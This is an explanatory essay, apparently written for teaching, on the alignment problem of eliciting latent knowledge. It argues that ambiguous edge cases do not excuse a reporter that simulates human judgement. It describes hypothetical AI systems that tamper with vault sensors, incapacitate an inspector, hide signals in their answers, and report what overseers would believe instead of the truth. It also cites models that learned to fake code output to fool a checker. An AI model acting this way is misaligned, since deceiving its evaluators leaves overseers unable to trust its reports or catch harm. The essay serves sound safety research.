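# Why ambiguous edge cases may not excuse failures to elicit latent knowledge

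## The diamond in the vault and two ways an AI can answer questions about it

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. A capable AI may have knowledge that is latent, meaning hidden from the people who rely on it. The problem is how to train the AI to tell people what it knows when they ask, even when nobody can check the answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that streams camera images and laser range measurements to a human. Both have the same data, but the human cannot interpret the laser measurements, so the drone's software may have a far better estimate of the shape and distance of nearby objects.

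In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the problem the form most people now discuss and explained the difficulty with an imaginary vault. Some of the discussion since then has been more about language than machine learning. People question an AI in ordinary words, which can fit extraordinary situations badly. Whether that excuses an AI's misleading answer depends on details of the vault story.

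### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and actuators. The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to work the machinery, so an AI operates it. The core of this AI is a *predictor*, a model that developers train to predict future camera footage from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, and another model learns to imitate their judgements. The AI searches for the sequence of actions whose predicted footage scores best.

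Some plans are simple enough for a person to follow, but many are long combinations of actuator movements that a person can't interpret, so the owner has only the footage to judge them by. A plan that keeps the diamond on its pedestal produces good footage, but so does one that swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, or one that alters the camera feed to keep showing a diamond after a thief has taken it. Making sensors show a good outcome that has not happened is usually called *sensor tampering*. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a retelling for general readers, reduces the trick to a thief who tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The AI in this version might easily be able to stop him, but its training rewarded good footage, and the photograph produces footage as good as the diamond does.

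Christiano and colleagues think installing more sensors is sensible, but they do not want safety to rest on it. A sophisticated enough plan might defeat any number of cameras, and the owner would be constantly competing with his own security system. They count a person sent into the vault to look as one more sensor, which the AI could also defeat. In the worst case, it incapacitates the visitor and writes the visitor's report itself.

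They propose to use the predictor's own information instead. Suppose the predictor correctly forecasts that the screen will show a diamond because a robber is going to interfere with the camera. Then the interference must appear somewhere in the predictor's calculation, or the forecast would have been wrong. The missing fact is also easy to state, since people understand what it means for a camera not to show what is in the room. If the owner could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get the answer "no", he could reject the plan without knowing how the theft works.

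### Two reporters with the same training record

The predictor only produces video, so Christiano and colleagues add a *reporter*, a part of the model that answers questions in ordinary language from the predictor's internal state. In a neural network, the reporter can be a second output branch, or "head". It shares all the computation the predictor uses to work out what is going on, but outputs answers instead of video.

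Training the reporter requires correct answers, and nobody can supply them for the plans that matter most. The baseline method is to train only on questions that people can answer with confidence. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can tell everything that happened from the video and the list of actions. It sometimes tries to tamper with the sensors, but only in ways that any observer would notice. The developers then hope that a reporter that answers every easy question correctly will also answer hard ones honestly. The hope is reasonable on its face because the predictor already has a model of the situation, and putting that model into words may be the most natural way to answer.

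To see how the hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor is a Bayes net, a network of variables joined by arrows in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables that point to it. One variable might stand for whether the diamond is in the room and another for the voltage on a certain wire. Given the first stretch of video and a plan, the predictor infers how probable the values of all the other variables are and uses these probabilities to predict the second stretch of video. They also assume that the people who label the training data reason with a Bayes net, but one with different variables.

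Two different reporters fit this picture. The *direct translator* uses the predictor's variables to compute the value of each variable in the person's net, then answers the question from those values. The *human simulator* takes from the predictor only what a person could have seen (the first video, the plan and the predicted second video). It runs the person's own reasoning on these and answers with the conclusion the person would have reached.

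A little notation shows why training cannot tell them apart. Write z for the predictor's internal state on some plan, and o(z) for the part of it that a person could observe. Let H(o(z)) be the answer a person gives after observing that part, and let T(z) be the answer that comes from translating the whole state. People wrote the training labels after watching the videos, so every label is H(o(z)), which is exactly what the human simulator computes. On easy plans people are right, so T(z) equals H(o(z)) for every example in the training set. Both reporters therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and a million more examples of the same kind would leave them level. The two functions differ only where o(z) misleads a person and z does not. For the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" the cases look like this:

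| Plan | Predicted footage | What happens in the vault | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple plan, in training | Diamond on pedestal | Diamond on pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft, in training | Empty pedestal | Diamond gone | No | No |
| Theft with a doctored feed that people cannot detect | Diamond on pedestal | Diamond gone | No | Yes |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, published after a contest for solutions in early 2022, compares the first and last of these cases as two worlds with identical footage. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both worlds, since everything it uses is the same in both. If the AI then chooses plans with this reporter's help, tampering is rewarded again, and the owner is no better off than with the camera alone.

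Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious whether gradient descent (the procedure that adjusts a network step by step to reduce its loss) would find the human simulator or the translator. But they note that any mistake in the labels favours the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake while the translator is penalised for answering correctly.

Friedl and colleagues have since turned both observations into theorems. They define an honest answer as the one that the AI's own model of the world makes most probable given what it observes, and an "evaluation simulator" as an AI that gives whatever answer its evaluator would think true. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, then every AI that performs optimally under all changes of conditions is an evaluation simulator. If the evaluator is perfect throughout training and errs only in some situation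 outside it, a training method that does not distinguish between equally capable AIs may still produce an evaluation simulator. The second theorem is the one that applies to the vault. It shows that correct feedback on behaviour cannot guarantee honesty, but not how often training would go wrong in practice.

### Different concepts for the same room

The direct translator must translate the predictor's variables into the person's, and the two sets may have little in common. *Ontology mismatch* is a difference between the basic concepts a model uses to represent the world and those that people use. A person might have a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The predictor might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is at that point, and no variable for the diamond.

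Translation is easy in this instance. The reporter goes through the points, finds the diamond, and checks which of the person's options its coordinates fall under. Translation gets harder as the predictor's picture of the world moves further from the person's, for example if the predictor tracks atoms or the fields of fundamental physics and the reporter must find the diamond in those. Penalising complicated reporters during training may therefore fail to select the translator. The penalty favours the translator when its dictionary is simpler than the simulator's working model of a whole human mind. But the dictionary grows with the predictor, while the simulator's size depends only on the person it simulates. For a large enough predictor, the dictionary could become the more complicated of the two, and the penalty would then select the human simulator.

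Christiano and colleagues consider the physics example a useful illustration but do not expect it to come true. They worry more about models whose internal workings match nothing a person would recognise as a concept. They also concede that they cannot say precisely what a correct translation is. Intuitively, it combines two correspondences, one from the predictor's variables to reality and one from reality to the person's variables, but nobody has defined either exactly. They proceed anyway because they can construct cases in which the right translation is clear.

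### The builder, the breaker and the worst case

Their research method is a game between two roles. A *builder* proposes a training method. A *breaker* describes a situation in which it might fail, including how the predictor works internally. The builder says which reporter the method should produce in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter it could produce instead. The builder may object that the breaker's story is implausible and demand more detail. If the story remains plausible, the builder must find another method.

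The baseline method and the human simulator make up the first round. In the second, the builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people who are watching, and supply the labels. A reporter that imitates the watchers now gets some answers wrong, because the labels reflect the operator's knowledge of the trick she used. Suppose people could think of a hundred software flaws in the camera, and she exploits one that the watchers did not think of. The breaker replies with a reporter that imitates a more thorough person who checks for all hundred. That reporter has a perfect record in training, but it fails when a far more capable AI corrupts the camera's memory through an effect in the transistors that no human knows about.

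The game can end with a method that seems to work on paper and is ready for experiments, or with a test case that defeats every method anyone can think of. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the game to the public with a 2022 contest, which drew 197 proposals. ARC paid out $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions, and its staff sorted the main families of proposals by the counterexamples they ran into.

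The game follows the *worst-case standard*, under which a training method fails if there is one plausible situation, even an unlikely one, where it yields a clearly wrong report that the model knows to be wrong. Christiano and colleagues agree that real models will be messier than an AI that reasons purely by inference in a Bayes net. But they argue that a model could reason that way about some things some of the time, and that it would be odd for a sound method to break down in those cases. In *My research methodology*, Christiano likewise drops an algorithm and looks for another once he finds a single failure story consistent with what he knows about the world.

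The case for this severe rule rests partly on timing. A method that works on AI of roughly human ability may stop working soon afterwards, especially if it relies on the AI being unable to outsmart people. There may be little warning and little time to invent a replacement. The failures are also hard to study in advance, because the models that would exhibit them do not exist yet. The other arguments concern the research itself. With simplified examples, a researcher can test many methods on paper in the time it takes to run one experiment, and an ambitious target narrows the search. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

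The standard guards against existing methods for aligning and controlling AI breaking down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. Its best-known advocate, Christiano, guessed that the chance of this is 20–30% in *Returning to ARC* (2026), written as he resumed leading the organisation. ARC now looks for mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave. A breaker's victory shows only that a method could fail, and Astral Codex Ten grants that many of the objections in the game will strike readers as speculative or nitpicky.

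### Questions that may have no answer

The breaker also needs everyone to agree that the bad reporter's answer was wrong, but ambiguity in human concepts can prevent that agreement. Suppose a plan takes the diamond apart atom by atom and then rebuilds it on the pedestal, while the predictor tracks every atom. Competent English speakers could disagree about whether the diamond is still there, and more information about the atoms would not settle the matter. Neither "yes" nor "no" would then be a clearly false answer from the reporter.

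There are reasons to suspect that cases like this are common where ELK matters. The two reporters give different answers only about plans that people cannot follow, and those plans are also where one would expect to find bizarre states of the world. The search for high-scoring plans might even favour such states. In the comments on ARC's announcement of the report, Charlie Steiner worried that optimisation pressure could turn up exactly the cases where it matters how people happen to define "the same diamond". Ontology mismatch is another reason, since the predictor may contain nothing that corresponds to the person's concept. Friedl and colleagues avoid this problem in their proofs by assuming that the AI and its developers share one set of variables, and they ask what it would even mean to answer honestly about a variable that maps to nothing in one's model of the world.

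One might excuse the human simulator by arguing that human concepts give no answer in the strange situations where it disagrees with the direct translator. If so, perhaps its answers there were not wrong, and the breaker has not found a failure.

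## Why borderline cases leave the clear failures standing

The excuse starts from something true, that some strange situations have no determinate answer, and draws a conclusion about all of the human simulator's wrong answers. Christiano and colleagues grant the starting point. They accept that in many border cases nobody can say which answer is correct, and they advise researchers on ELK mostly to ignore them. Their case against a training method does not depend on such cases. Spelled out in steps, it is:

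1. A training method fails the worst-case standard if there is one plausible situation in which it yields a clearly wrong answer that the model knows to be wrong.
2. The human simulator uses only what people could observe, so it gives the same answer about any two situations that look the same to them.
3. Some pairs of situations look the same to people although the diamond is clearly safe in one and clearly gone in the other.
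4. The predictor represents the difference between the two situations and understands the question.
5. The training method may produce the human simulator.

If all five premises hold, the method fails. None of them is about how many borderline situations exist, so finding more such situations does not weaken the argument. To reject the conclusion, a critic has to deny one of the premises.

Premise 2 is secure because it follows from how the human simulator works. Premise 1 is a rule for research, and a critic may prefer to judge reporters by their average score, which borderline cases do affect. Premise 4 depends partly on what it takes for a model to know something, which is itself a hard problem. Ambiguity mainly threatens premise 3, because if every situation in which the two reporters disagree were borderline, no clearly safe diamond would have a clearly stolen counterpart. Premise 5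 is a claim about machine learning, supported by the many failed attempts to rule out the human simulator.

### What the breaker has to establish

Christiano and colleagues require the breaker to show that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong.

The condition about understanding excludes cases where a model misleads its owner only because it misunderstood the question. For example, a model that had picked up an odd meaning for "diamond" might report faithfully and still give its owner a false impression. A model has what it needs to interpret the owner's question if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about the words involved, such as whether a diamond is "still in the room" in each of hundreds of imagined cases.

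*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* calls an answer unambiguously wrong when the question is about something concrete that people easily understand and the situation is a central example of its kind. People need not understand how the situation came about. Nobody may be able to understand the events that led to a theft, but the owner can still understand that the diamond is no longer in the room.

Knowledge is easiest to establish when the model correctly predicts the consequences of an event while denying that the event took place. (Christiano and colleagues give a longer list of criteria for knowledge, which they do not regard as a definition.)

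They contrast two ways of stealing a diamond. In one, a robber very quickly swaps it for a fake and runs away with the real one. In the other, someone replaces its atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years. They call the swap a central example of undetectable robbery and the slow replacement a non-central one.

Both plans can leave the footage unchanged, and both end with none of the original atoms on the pedestal, so counting atoms doesn't explain the difference between them. After the swap, the owner's diamond is in the robber's bag and a different object is on the pedestal. During the slow replacement, no diamond ever leaves the room, and two people who know every detail could disagree about whether the final stone is the one the owner bought. Christiano and colleagues think the causes of a gradual replacement can settle much of what the end state doesn't, but the swap is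 clear without considering the causes.

A strange method of theft does not make the result borderline either. In Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, an AI covertly builds tiny machines that take apart the objects in a room and replace them with fakes that look the same from outside. The machines can imitate the results of almost any experiment. If a visitor breaks an egg, they simulate the sound of the shell cracking and quickly make a yolk. Nobody watching would understand the plan, and no sensor would reveal it. But if the machines have taken apart the diamond and left a shell that reflects light like a diamond, the answer to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" is plainly "no".

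A plan can be impossible to follow even though its result is an ordinary theft. This removes one reason for thinking that the two reporters disagree only in cases that language can't clearly describe. It is unclear how often such plans have ordinary results, especially if something selects plans for being borderline, but Premise 3 requires only one pair, and the quick swap provides it.

### Blurred boundaries and clear sides

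In an old example from philosophy, no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest, but a man with no hair is clearly bald. Concluding from this that nobody is clearly bald is called the continuum fallacy, or the fallacy of the beard. Likewise, no exact number of replaced atoms marks the point where the diamond stops being the owner's, but a diamond in a robber's bag is clearly not on the pedestal.

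The philosopher Kit Fine developed an influential theory of vague language in the 1970s that lets us state this exactly. A vague word can be made precise in many ways that all respect its ordinary use. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. In the vault example, these are the acceptable readings of a question. "The diamond is on the pedestal" is false on every acceptable reading after the quick swap, but true on some and false on others after the slow replacement.

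The excuse also confuses two reasons for being unsure. A person watching doctored footage may be unsure, or confidently mistaken, because she lacks information, while a person who knows the position of every atom may still be unsure because the word "diamond" does not settle the matter. Christiano and colleagues limit their problem to questions whose right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening in the world. We can test whether a case qualifies by telling the owner what happened. He will immediately say the diamond is gone if he learns of the swap, but he may still hesitate after learning about each atom in the slow replacement. The human simulator's answer about the swap is wrong because the human it simulates lacks information that the predictor has.

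A critic could take "the diamond is on the pedestal" to mean just "a person who saw this footage would believe that the diamond is on the pedestal". The human simulator would then never be wrong. Every label in the training set fits this reading as well as the usual one, so the data cannot rule it out. If the reading were acceptable, there would be no clear failures, and premise 3 would be false.

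Ordinary usage rules out treating "the diamond is on the pedestal" as a claim about how things seem. People who learn that the footage was doctored take back what they said, rather than saying that the diamond was on the pedestal until they found out. The owner also questions the reporter because he suspects that the footage might mislead him, which it could not do if the diamond's seeming to be there were enough to make the claim true. The argument against the excuse depends only on the judgement that being somewhere differs from seeming to be there, which seems about as safe as any judgement about language.

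### Counting errors when some scenes have no answer

We can also use acceptable readings to work out how much borderline cases can distort a comparison between reporters. Let R be the set of acceptable readings of a question. Each reading r in R gives an answer r(s) for every scene s. A scene is clear if all the readings in R give the same answer, and borderline otherwise. A reporter f makes an error about s under reading r if f(s) differs from r(s).

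In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 scenes that all look safe to a person, the diamond is clearly safe in 700, a robber has clearly swapped it for a fake in 200, and the remaining 100 are borderline. The human simulator outputs "safe" for every scene. It is wrong about all 200 swaps under every reading of "safe", and about any borderline scenes that the chosen reading counts as unsafe, so it makes between 200 and 300 errors.

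The direct translator is right about all 900 clear scenes. On the borderline scenes it may say anything, and in the worst case the chosen reading goes against it every time, so it makes at most 100 errors. The totals depend on the reading and on what the translator happens to say:

| Reading | Human simulator's errors | Translator's errors if it calls every borderline scene safe | Translator's errors if it calls every borderline scene unsafe |
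|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 borderline scenes are safe | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| 50 are safe and 50 unsafe | 250 | 50 | 50 |
| All 100 are unsafe | 300 | 100 | 0 |

The gap between the reporters is always at least 100, and it is that small only under the most lenient reading, with a translator that labels every borderline scene unsafe. If the translator labels all of those scenes safe, as the other reporter does, the two make the same errors there and the gap is exactly 200 under every reading.

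The same reasoning works for any batch in which every scene looks safe. Suppose the batch contains k clear failures and m borderline scenes. Neither reporter makes an error on the clearly safe scenes, and the simulator makes one more error than the translator on each clear failure. On each borderline scene, the simulator may make one more error than the translator, the same number, or one fewer. In total, the simulator makes at least k − m more errors than the translator under every acceptable reading.

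This guarantee fails when borderline scenes outnumber clear failures. Suppose another batch of 1,000 has 895 clearly safe scenes, 5 clear swaps and 100 borderline scenes, and the lenient reading counts the borderline scenes as safe. The simulator makes 5 errors and scores 99.5%. A translator that calls every borderline scene unsafe makes 100 errors and scores 90%. A developer who chose by average score would pick the simulator, which reports every clear swap as safe. So a critic who rejects the worst-case standard has a point about averages, though the remedy may be to leave the borderline scenes out of the score. On the clear scenes alone, the simulator makes one error for each swap and the translator makes none.

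The worst-case standard avoids the trouble because it does not add up results across scenes. A reporter fails if its answer about some scene s is wrong under every reading in R and the model knows better. A borderline scene can never meet this condition, because at least one acceptable reading agrees with whichever answer the reporter gives. Borderline scenes therefore cannot count against the translator, and no number of them can offset one swap that the simulator reports as safe. In both batches the simulator fails and the translator passes.

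A reporter can make an error under every acceptable reading without being clearly wrong about any particular scene. If there are two borderline scenes and only two acceptable readings, each of which counts a different scene as unsafe, then a reporter that labels both scenes safe makes one error under either reading but isn't clearly wrong about either scene. A breaker who could say only that the reporter must have gone wrong somewhere would not have a counterexample. Christiano and colleagues ask for a particular situation, and the quick swap is one.

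The boundary between clear and borderline scenes is blurred, since people may disagree about which readings are acceptable. Suppose that 40 of the 200 swaps in the batch are disputable. Then k is 160 and m is 140, and the guaranteed gap shrinks from 100 to 20. With 60 disputable swaps there is no guaranteed gap. The worst-case verdict changes only if the critic has, for every swap, an acceptable reading on which the diamond stayed in place.

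For questions about quantities, Christiano and colleagues similarly require the gap between the reporter's answer and the better one to be large compared with any ambiguity in how people define the quantity. If acceptable ways of counting give between 40 and 43 people in a building, an answer of 41 is not clearly wrong, but an answer of 3 is.

### A world whose facts are exact

The vault story is informal, so its clear failure might depend on details the story leaves vague. Christiano and colleagues compare their vague counterexamples to a mathematician's informal proof, which is acceptable as long as someone could fill in the details if asked. They fill in the details for one case, set in the Game of Life.

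John Conway's Game of Life takes place on a grid of cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead in the next step. In the example, this grid is the whole world, and its inhabitants observe only the total number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 square.

The predictor has learned the true rules. Its internal state is a probability distribution over complete histories of the grid. It discards the histories that conflict with the observed counts, rescales the probabilities of the rest, and uses them to predict future counts. The inhabitants think in terms of objects. An object they call D has size 5 and moves diagonally, and one they call E has size 13 and moves along rows or columns faster than D. Other objects stay still, flicker or move back and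 forth, and the inhabitants call anything that confuses them "active" or "stable". Each familiar object corresponds to a precise pattern of cells, and D is the one that players of the game call a glider.

Suppose that every question has the form "What is the probability that this object is at this place at this time?" The translator looks up the pattern for the object and adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which the pattern is there. The human simulator extracts the counts from each history, works out what an inhabitant would infer from them, and averages the results. If p(c) is the predictor's probability for history c, the two answers are

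translator: the sum over c of p(c) × [1 if the pattern is there in c, otherwise 0]

simulator: the sum over c of p(c) × (the probability an inhabitant gives to the object after seeing the counts in c)

A deception like the one in the vault is still possible under these definitions. Suppose a large, intricate arrangement of cells, containing no glider, removes five live cells from one square and adds five to the diagonally adjacent one, with the timing of a passing glider. The predictor knows the exact rules and has seen many earlier counts. It has eliminated all but two histories, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and neither contains a glider. An inhabitant whose list of objects includes nothing like this arrangement sees a count of five moving diagonally and is 98% sure that it is a D. The translator's answer is 0. The simulator's answer is 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.98, or 98%.

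Whether the pattern is in the grid has a definite answer. Someone who knew all the cells could check, and would find that the simulator was wrong and that the predictor's own state showed it. As in the vault, a penalty on complicated reporters might favour the simulator, because the translator's dictionary of patterns grows faster with the size of the objects than the inhabitants' rules do. A penalty on slow reporters could have the same effect, because the translator must match every cell while the simulator works with coarse counts.

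The example is precise because Christiano and colleagues stipulate a dictionary that links D to a pattern. They supply none for "active", and a question about active regions might well have borderline cases in this world too. But the example does show that the failure can occur without any indeterminacy.

Friedl and colleagues reach the same result more generally, since their theorems about evaluation simulators assume that every question refers unambiguously to one variable. In one of their examples, an engineer labels code as correct or incorrect, and every label in the training set is right. Later the AI examines code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. An AI that predicts correctness and an AI that predicts the engineer's verdict did equally well in training, but they now give opposite answers. If the program has an exact specification, no dispute about the meaning of "correct"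 could excuse the second AI.

### The search for a method without clear failures

Premise 5, that training may produce the human simulator, would be false for a method that reliably produced the translator instead. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) 2022 contest was the best organised search for such a method. Its announcement, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, described the problem as unsolved in the worst case, because ARC's researchers could describe a clear failure for every training method they had thought of. They added that such failures might or might not come up in practice.

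Winning did not require a solution. A proposal had to survive the counterexamples already on a published list, so that the breaker would need to assume something new about the world to defeat it. The 32 prizes therefore record proposals that made the breaker work harder. In its account of the results, the Alignment Research Center describes a counterexample or an unresolved worry for each main family of entries, together about 90% of the submissions. Several families share a structure. Each finds some feature that should distinguish the translator from the simulator and rewards it, and the breaker then describes a simulator that has the feature as well:

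| Proposal | Why the translator should win | How a human simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's state | Its answers differ between worlds with identical footage | It uses the predictor's state as a random seed to choose among stories that fit the footage |
| Penalise reporters that are easy to turn into models of human behaviour | The simulator must contain a model of a person | It scrambles that model so thoroughly that adapting it is as hard as starting afresh |
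| Reward answers that help a second AI with some task | True answers carry useful information | It hides signals in its answers to questions about which people are unsure |
| Penalise abrupt changes of answer when the world changes only slightly | Its answers follow what happens in the room | The predictor may store facts in a form where tiny changes reverse their meaning, as inserting "not" does in a sentence |
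| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | Each step needs only a small update | The predictor starts using a new way of representing the world, and for that part the simulator is the cheaper addition |

The proposal about abrupt changes shows how reasonable these ideas were. Suppose a thief takes one second to put up a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the diamond. Each later attempt takes half as long as the one before, and by the tenth the screen goes up between two frames. The translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, while the simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". But it is hard to measure when the world has changed "only slightly", because the measurement relies on the predictor's internal state, and small changes in that state need not mean small changes in the world.

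None of these counterexamples depends on a borderline case. In each, the surviving reporter may still tell the owner that a quickly swapped diamond is safe. Some of them, however, depend on pessimistic assumptions about computing. One family of entries compressed the predictor's state to keep the information needed for honest answers and discard what a reporter would need to guess people's beliefs. ARC's counterexample was a compressor that simulates a person, but ARC conceded that this might not be computationally feasible and that the proposal does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder. ARC also treated the more elaborate ways of hiding signals in answers as a substantive extra assumption about the world, so it gave prizes to entries that forced the breaker to use them. One can therefore reasonably doubt that these entries fail, but the doubt is about whether the bad reporter could exist,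 not whether its answers would be wrong.

Proposals that rely on checking the vault more thoroughly run into similar trouble. One is to ask a second AI for an experiment that would expose any tampering, and to treat a state as suspicious if a short experiment does so. *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes an AI that can make its tampering take N steps to expose by spending 10N + 100 steps on it. After 200 steps of tampering, 10 steps expose it. After 3,100 steps, exposing it takes 300. Someone could tamper with an untouched vault and produce equally alarming evidence in only 200 steps, so the most thoroughly corrupted vault could look the safest.

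During the contest, ARC suspected that better training data would not be enough and that a solution would have to look inside the model. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about perfect feedback supports this, and they offer no method that avoids it.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) is a more recent proposal that still relies on training on feedback. It trains a language model under oversight of varying quality, conditions the model on that quality, and at deployment asks it to act as though an ideal evaluator were judging it. The hope is that the model already has some latent idea of what such an evaluator would accept. Several contest entries similarly planned to train on increasingly careful human judgements and rely on the model to extrapolate to the truth. ARC replied that the model might instead learn to imitate an evaluator who is better than any in the training data but still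 misses some tampering. Labelling each judgement with its evaluator's quality prevents that, but the model may then learn how judgements of each quality come about, and behave badly when asked for a quality that no real process could produce. If the comparison is fair, the newer method faces the same clear counterexample, because an ideal evaluator never supplied any of its training labels.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to prevent the human simulator from arising by changing what the AI learns from. Their system assigns probabilities to statements in ordinary language, and its training data record most sources as "someone claimed x" instead of "x". The AI then treats people's claims as evidence to explain, which is meant to avoid any tendency to say what people would say. In the vault, it would try to explain the footage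 and the owner's opinion of it, and would treat "the diamond is on the pedestal" as a hypothesis about the room. The design admits only statements that are either true or false, so it leaves out borderline questions.

One proof shows that, under assumptions about how training behaves and how rare dangerous predictors are, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that conceals harm in a coordinated way. It does not show that a hypothesis written in ordinary words will come to track the diamond instead of people's beliefs about it. The step that separates claims from facts is only a set of requirements, not a finished algorithm, and the accuracy of the predictions depends on further assumptions about what the statements mean. The proof makes a bad outcome improbable under stated conditions, but the breaker demands a guarantee that excludes it in every plausible situation.

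The Alignment Research Center (ARC) moved from proposing reporters to studying how models produce their predictions. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to distinguish cases in which a model predicts that the diamond will actually remain in the vault from cases in which it predicts only that the diamond will appear to. This keeps the clear case central. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* examines whether this can be done with a reasonable amount of computation. ARC's current search for mechanistic explanations of neural networks grew out of this work.

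A theorist who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 became very doubtful that its plan could succeed, and explains why in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. One objection is that some regularities in a model's behaviour have no deeper explanation, so ARC would need a way to tell these apart from behaviour that hides deception. A 2026 reply from ARC's side says the plan has since become bolder and easier to refute. ARC now expects to explain everything in a purely computational system, and to treat only facts about the outside data as given.

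Nobody appears to have a method that survives the breaker. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano says the plan depends on every computational phenomenon having a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely, and on it being feasible to find such explanations for neural networks, which he gives a less than even chance. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the plan fails, he thinks there is a significant probability of finding out within six to twelve months.

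## What ambiguous labels do to training

Borderline scenes cannot count against a finished reporter under the worst-case standard, but the training data may still contain them. Every scene in the training set needs a label, so if the facts about the diamond do not settle the answer, the labeller has to decide some other way. She may go by how normal the footage looks or what a colleague decided about a similar scene, or she may lean towards "yes" because most scenes that day were fine.

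The human simulator can learn these habits because it predicts people's answers, but the direct translator cannot. If a stone has lost half its original atoms, for example, the facts about the vault don't determine whether a particular labeller will call it the owner's diamond.

### A thousand labels in a million

Suppose, hypothetically, that a training set has a million yes-or-no labels. People have correctly labelled all but 1,000 of the scenes, which are clear. The other 1,000 are borderline, and people have settled them in a regular way that has nothing to do with the diamond. The translator happens to agree with them on half of the borderline scenes, so it disagrees with 500 labels and matches 99.95% of the total. The simulator matches them all. Training for exact agreement with people's answers therefore favours the simulator, even though no label is clearly false and the translator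 gives no clearly wrong answers. Outside the training set, the same simulator reports a quickly swapped diamond as safe.

The simulator's advantage of 500 labels in a million is small, and it might be outweighed by the training procedure's *inductive bias*, a tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, if that bias is towards the translator. Whether it is outweighed depends on the amount of data. Suppose that reporters give probabilities and that we measure their loss in bits, with 0 for a label the reporter was sure of and 1 for a label it gave a 50% chance. A translator that says 50% on every borderline scene loses 1,000 bits per million labels, while the simulator loses none. If we treat the bias towards the translator as a fixed advantage of 5,000 bits, the two are equal at five million labels and training favours the simulator beyond that, so more data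 of the same kind makes the problem worse.

The simulator's gain also depends on how predictable people are. Here are the losses on the 1,000 borderline labels if someone who knew the labellers' habits could predict each label with a given confidence:

| Confidence with which habits predict each label | Simulator's loss (bits) | Translator's loss (bits) | Simulator's lead (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
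| 100% | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 469 | 1,000 | 531 |
| 70% | 881 | 1,000 | 119 |
| 50% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Only the last row describes noise in the strict sense. If labellers choose labels at random for every borderline scene, both reporters incur the same loss on those scenes, so the labels don't affect the choice between them.

Some regular labelling habits are harmless too. Suppose every labeller counts a diamond as the owner's if more than half its atoms are original. That rule depends only on what is in the room and is an acceptable reading of the question, so the translator can learn it. Habits cause trouble when they depend on the labeller or on what she could see. These are hard to avoid in the vault, where people judge from footage. If someone has slowly replaced the diamond's atoms, the footage shows what looks like the same stone throughout, and people will label it "yes"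 without noticing that the case is ambiguous.

*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes the same problem for labels that are outright mistakes. One person puts objects on a pedestal, and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. Once, she slips on a banana peel and accidentally presses the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. A theory of what makes the button go down explains that label, but a theory of strawberries does not. Yudkowsky concludes that for a sufficiently intelligent AI, the most accurate model of the labels will always include the person who gives them. More careful supervision could prevent the slip or correct the label, but care alone does not help with a borderline scene, which has no correct label.

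The problem also extends beyond borderline scenes if the reporter answers in sentences. A comment on Christiano's post *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* points out that a correct answer can be worded in many ways, and a reporter trained to imitate people must pick the wording a person would have used. Predicting that choice probably takes a good understanding of how people think. Even a plain answer like "the diamond is gone" therefore includes an arbitrary choice of wording for the simulator to copy.

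### Regular errors and random ones

Recent experiments support the distinction between regular and random errors, though none of them compares the two reporters. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, using an automatic checker with deliberate errors to reward the answers. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed the final score. When the checker also accepted answers that were merely close, the models improved at first but then stalled below the level they reached with an accurate checker. When it accepted any answer containing the word "python", performance fell to nearly zero because the models learned to write code and make up its output.

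The number of checker errors did not predict how badly the models did. In one variant, the checker accepted only the near misses on one side of the correct answer, which halved the accepted range. It made fewer mistakes at the start of training, yet the models ended up worse. Not every systematic error was harmful, since models learned to work around a checker that rejected correct answers in a certain format. Unlike a reporter trained on fixed labels, these models could also drift towards whatever answers the checker wrongly accepted. Because sums have definite answers, the experiment concerns mistakes rather than indeterminacy.

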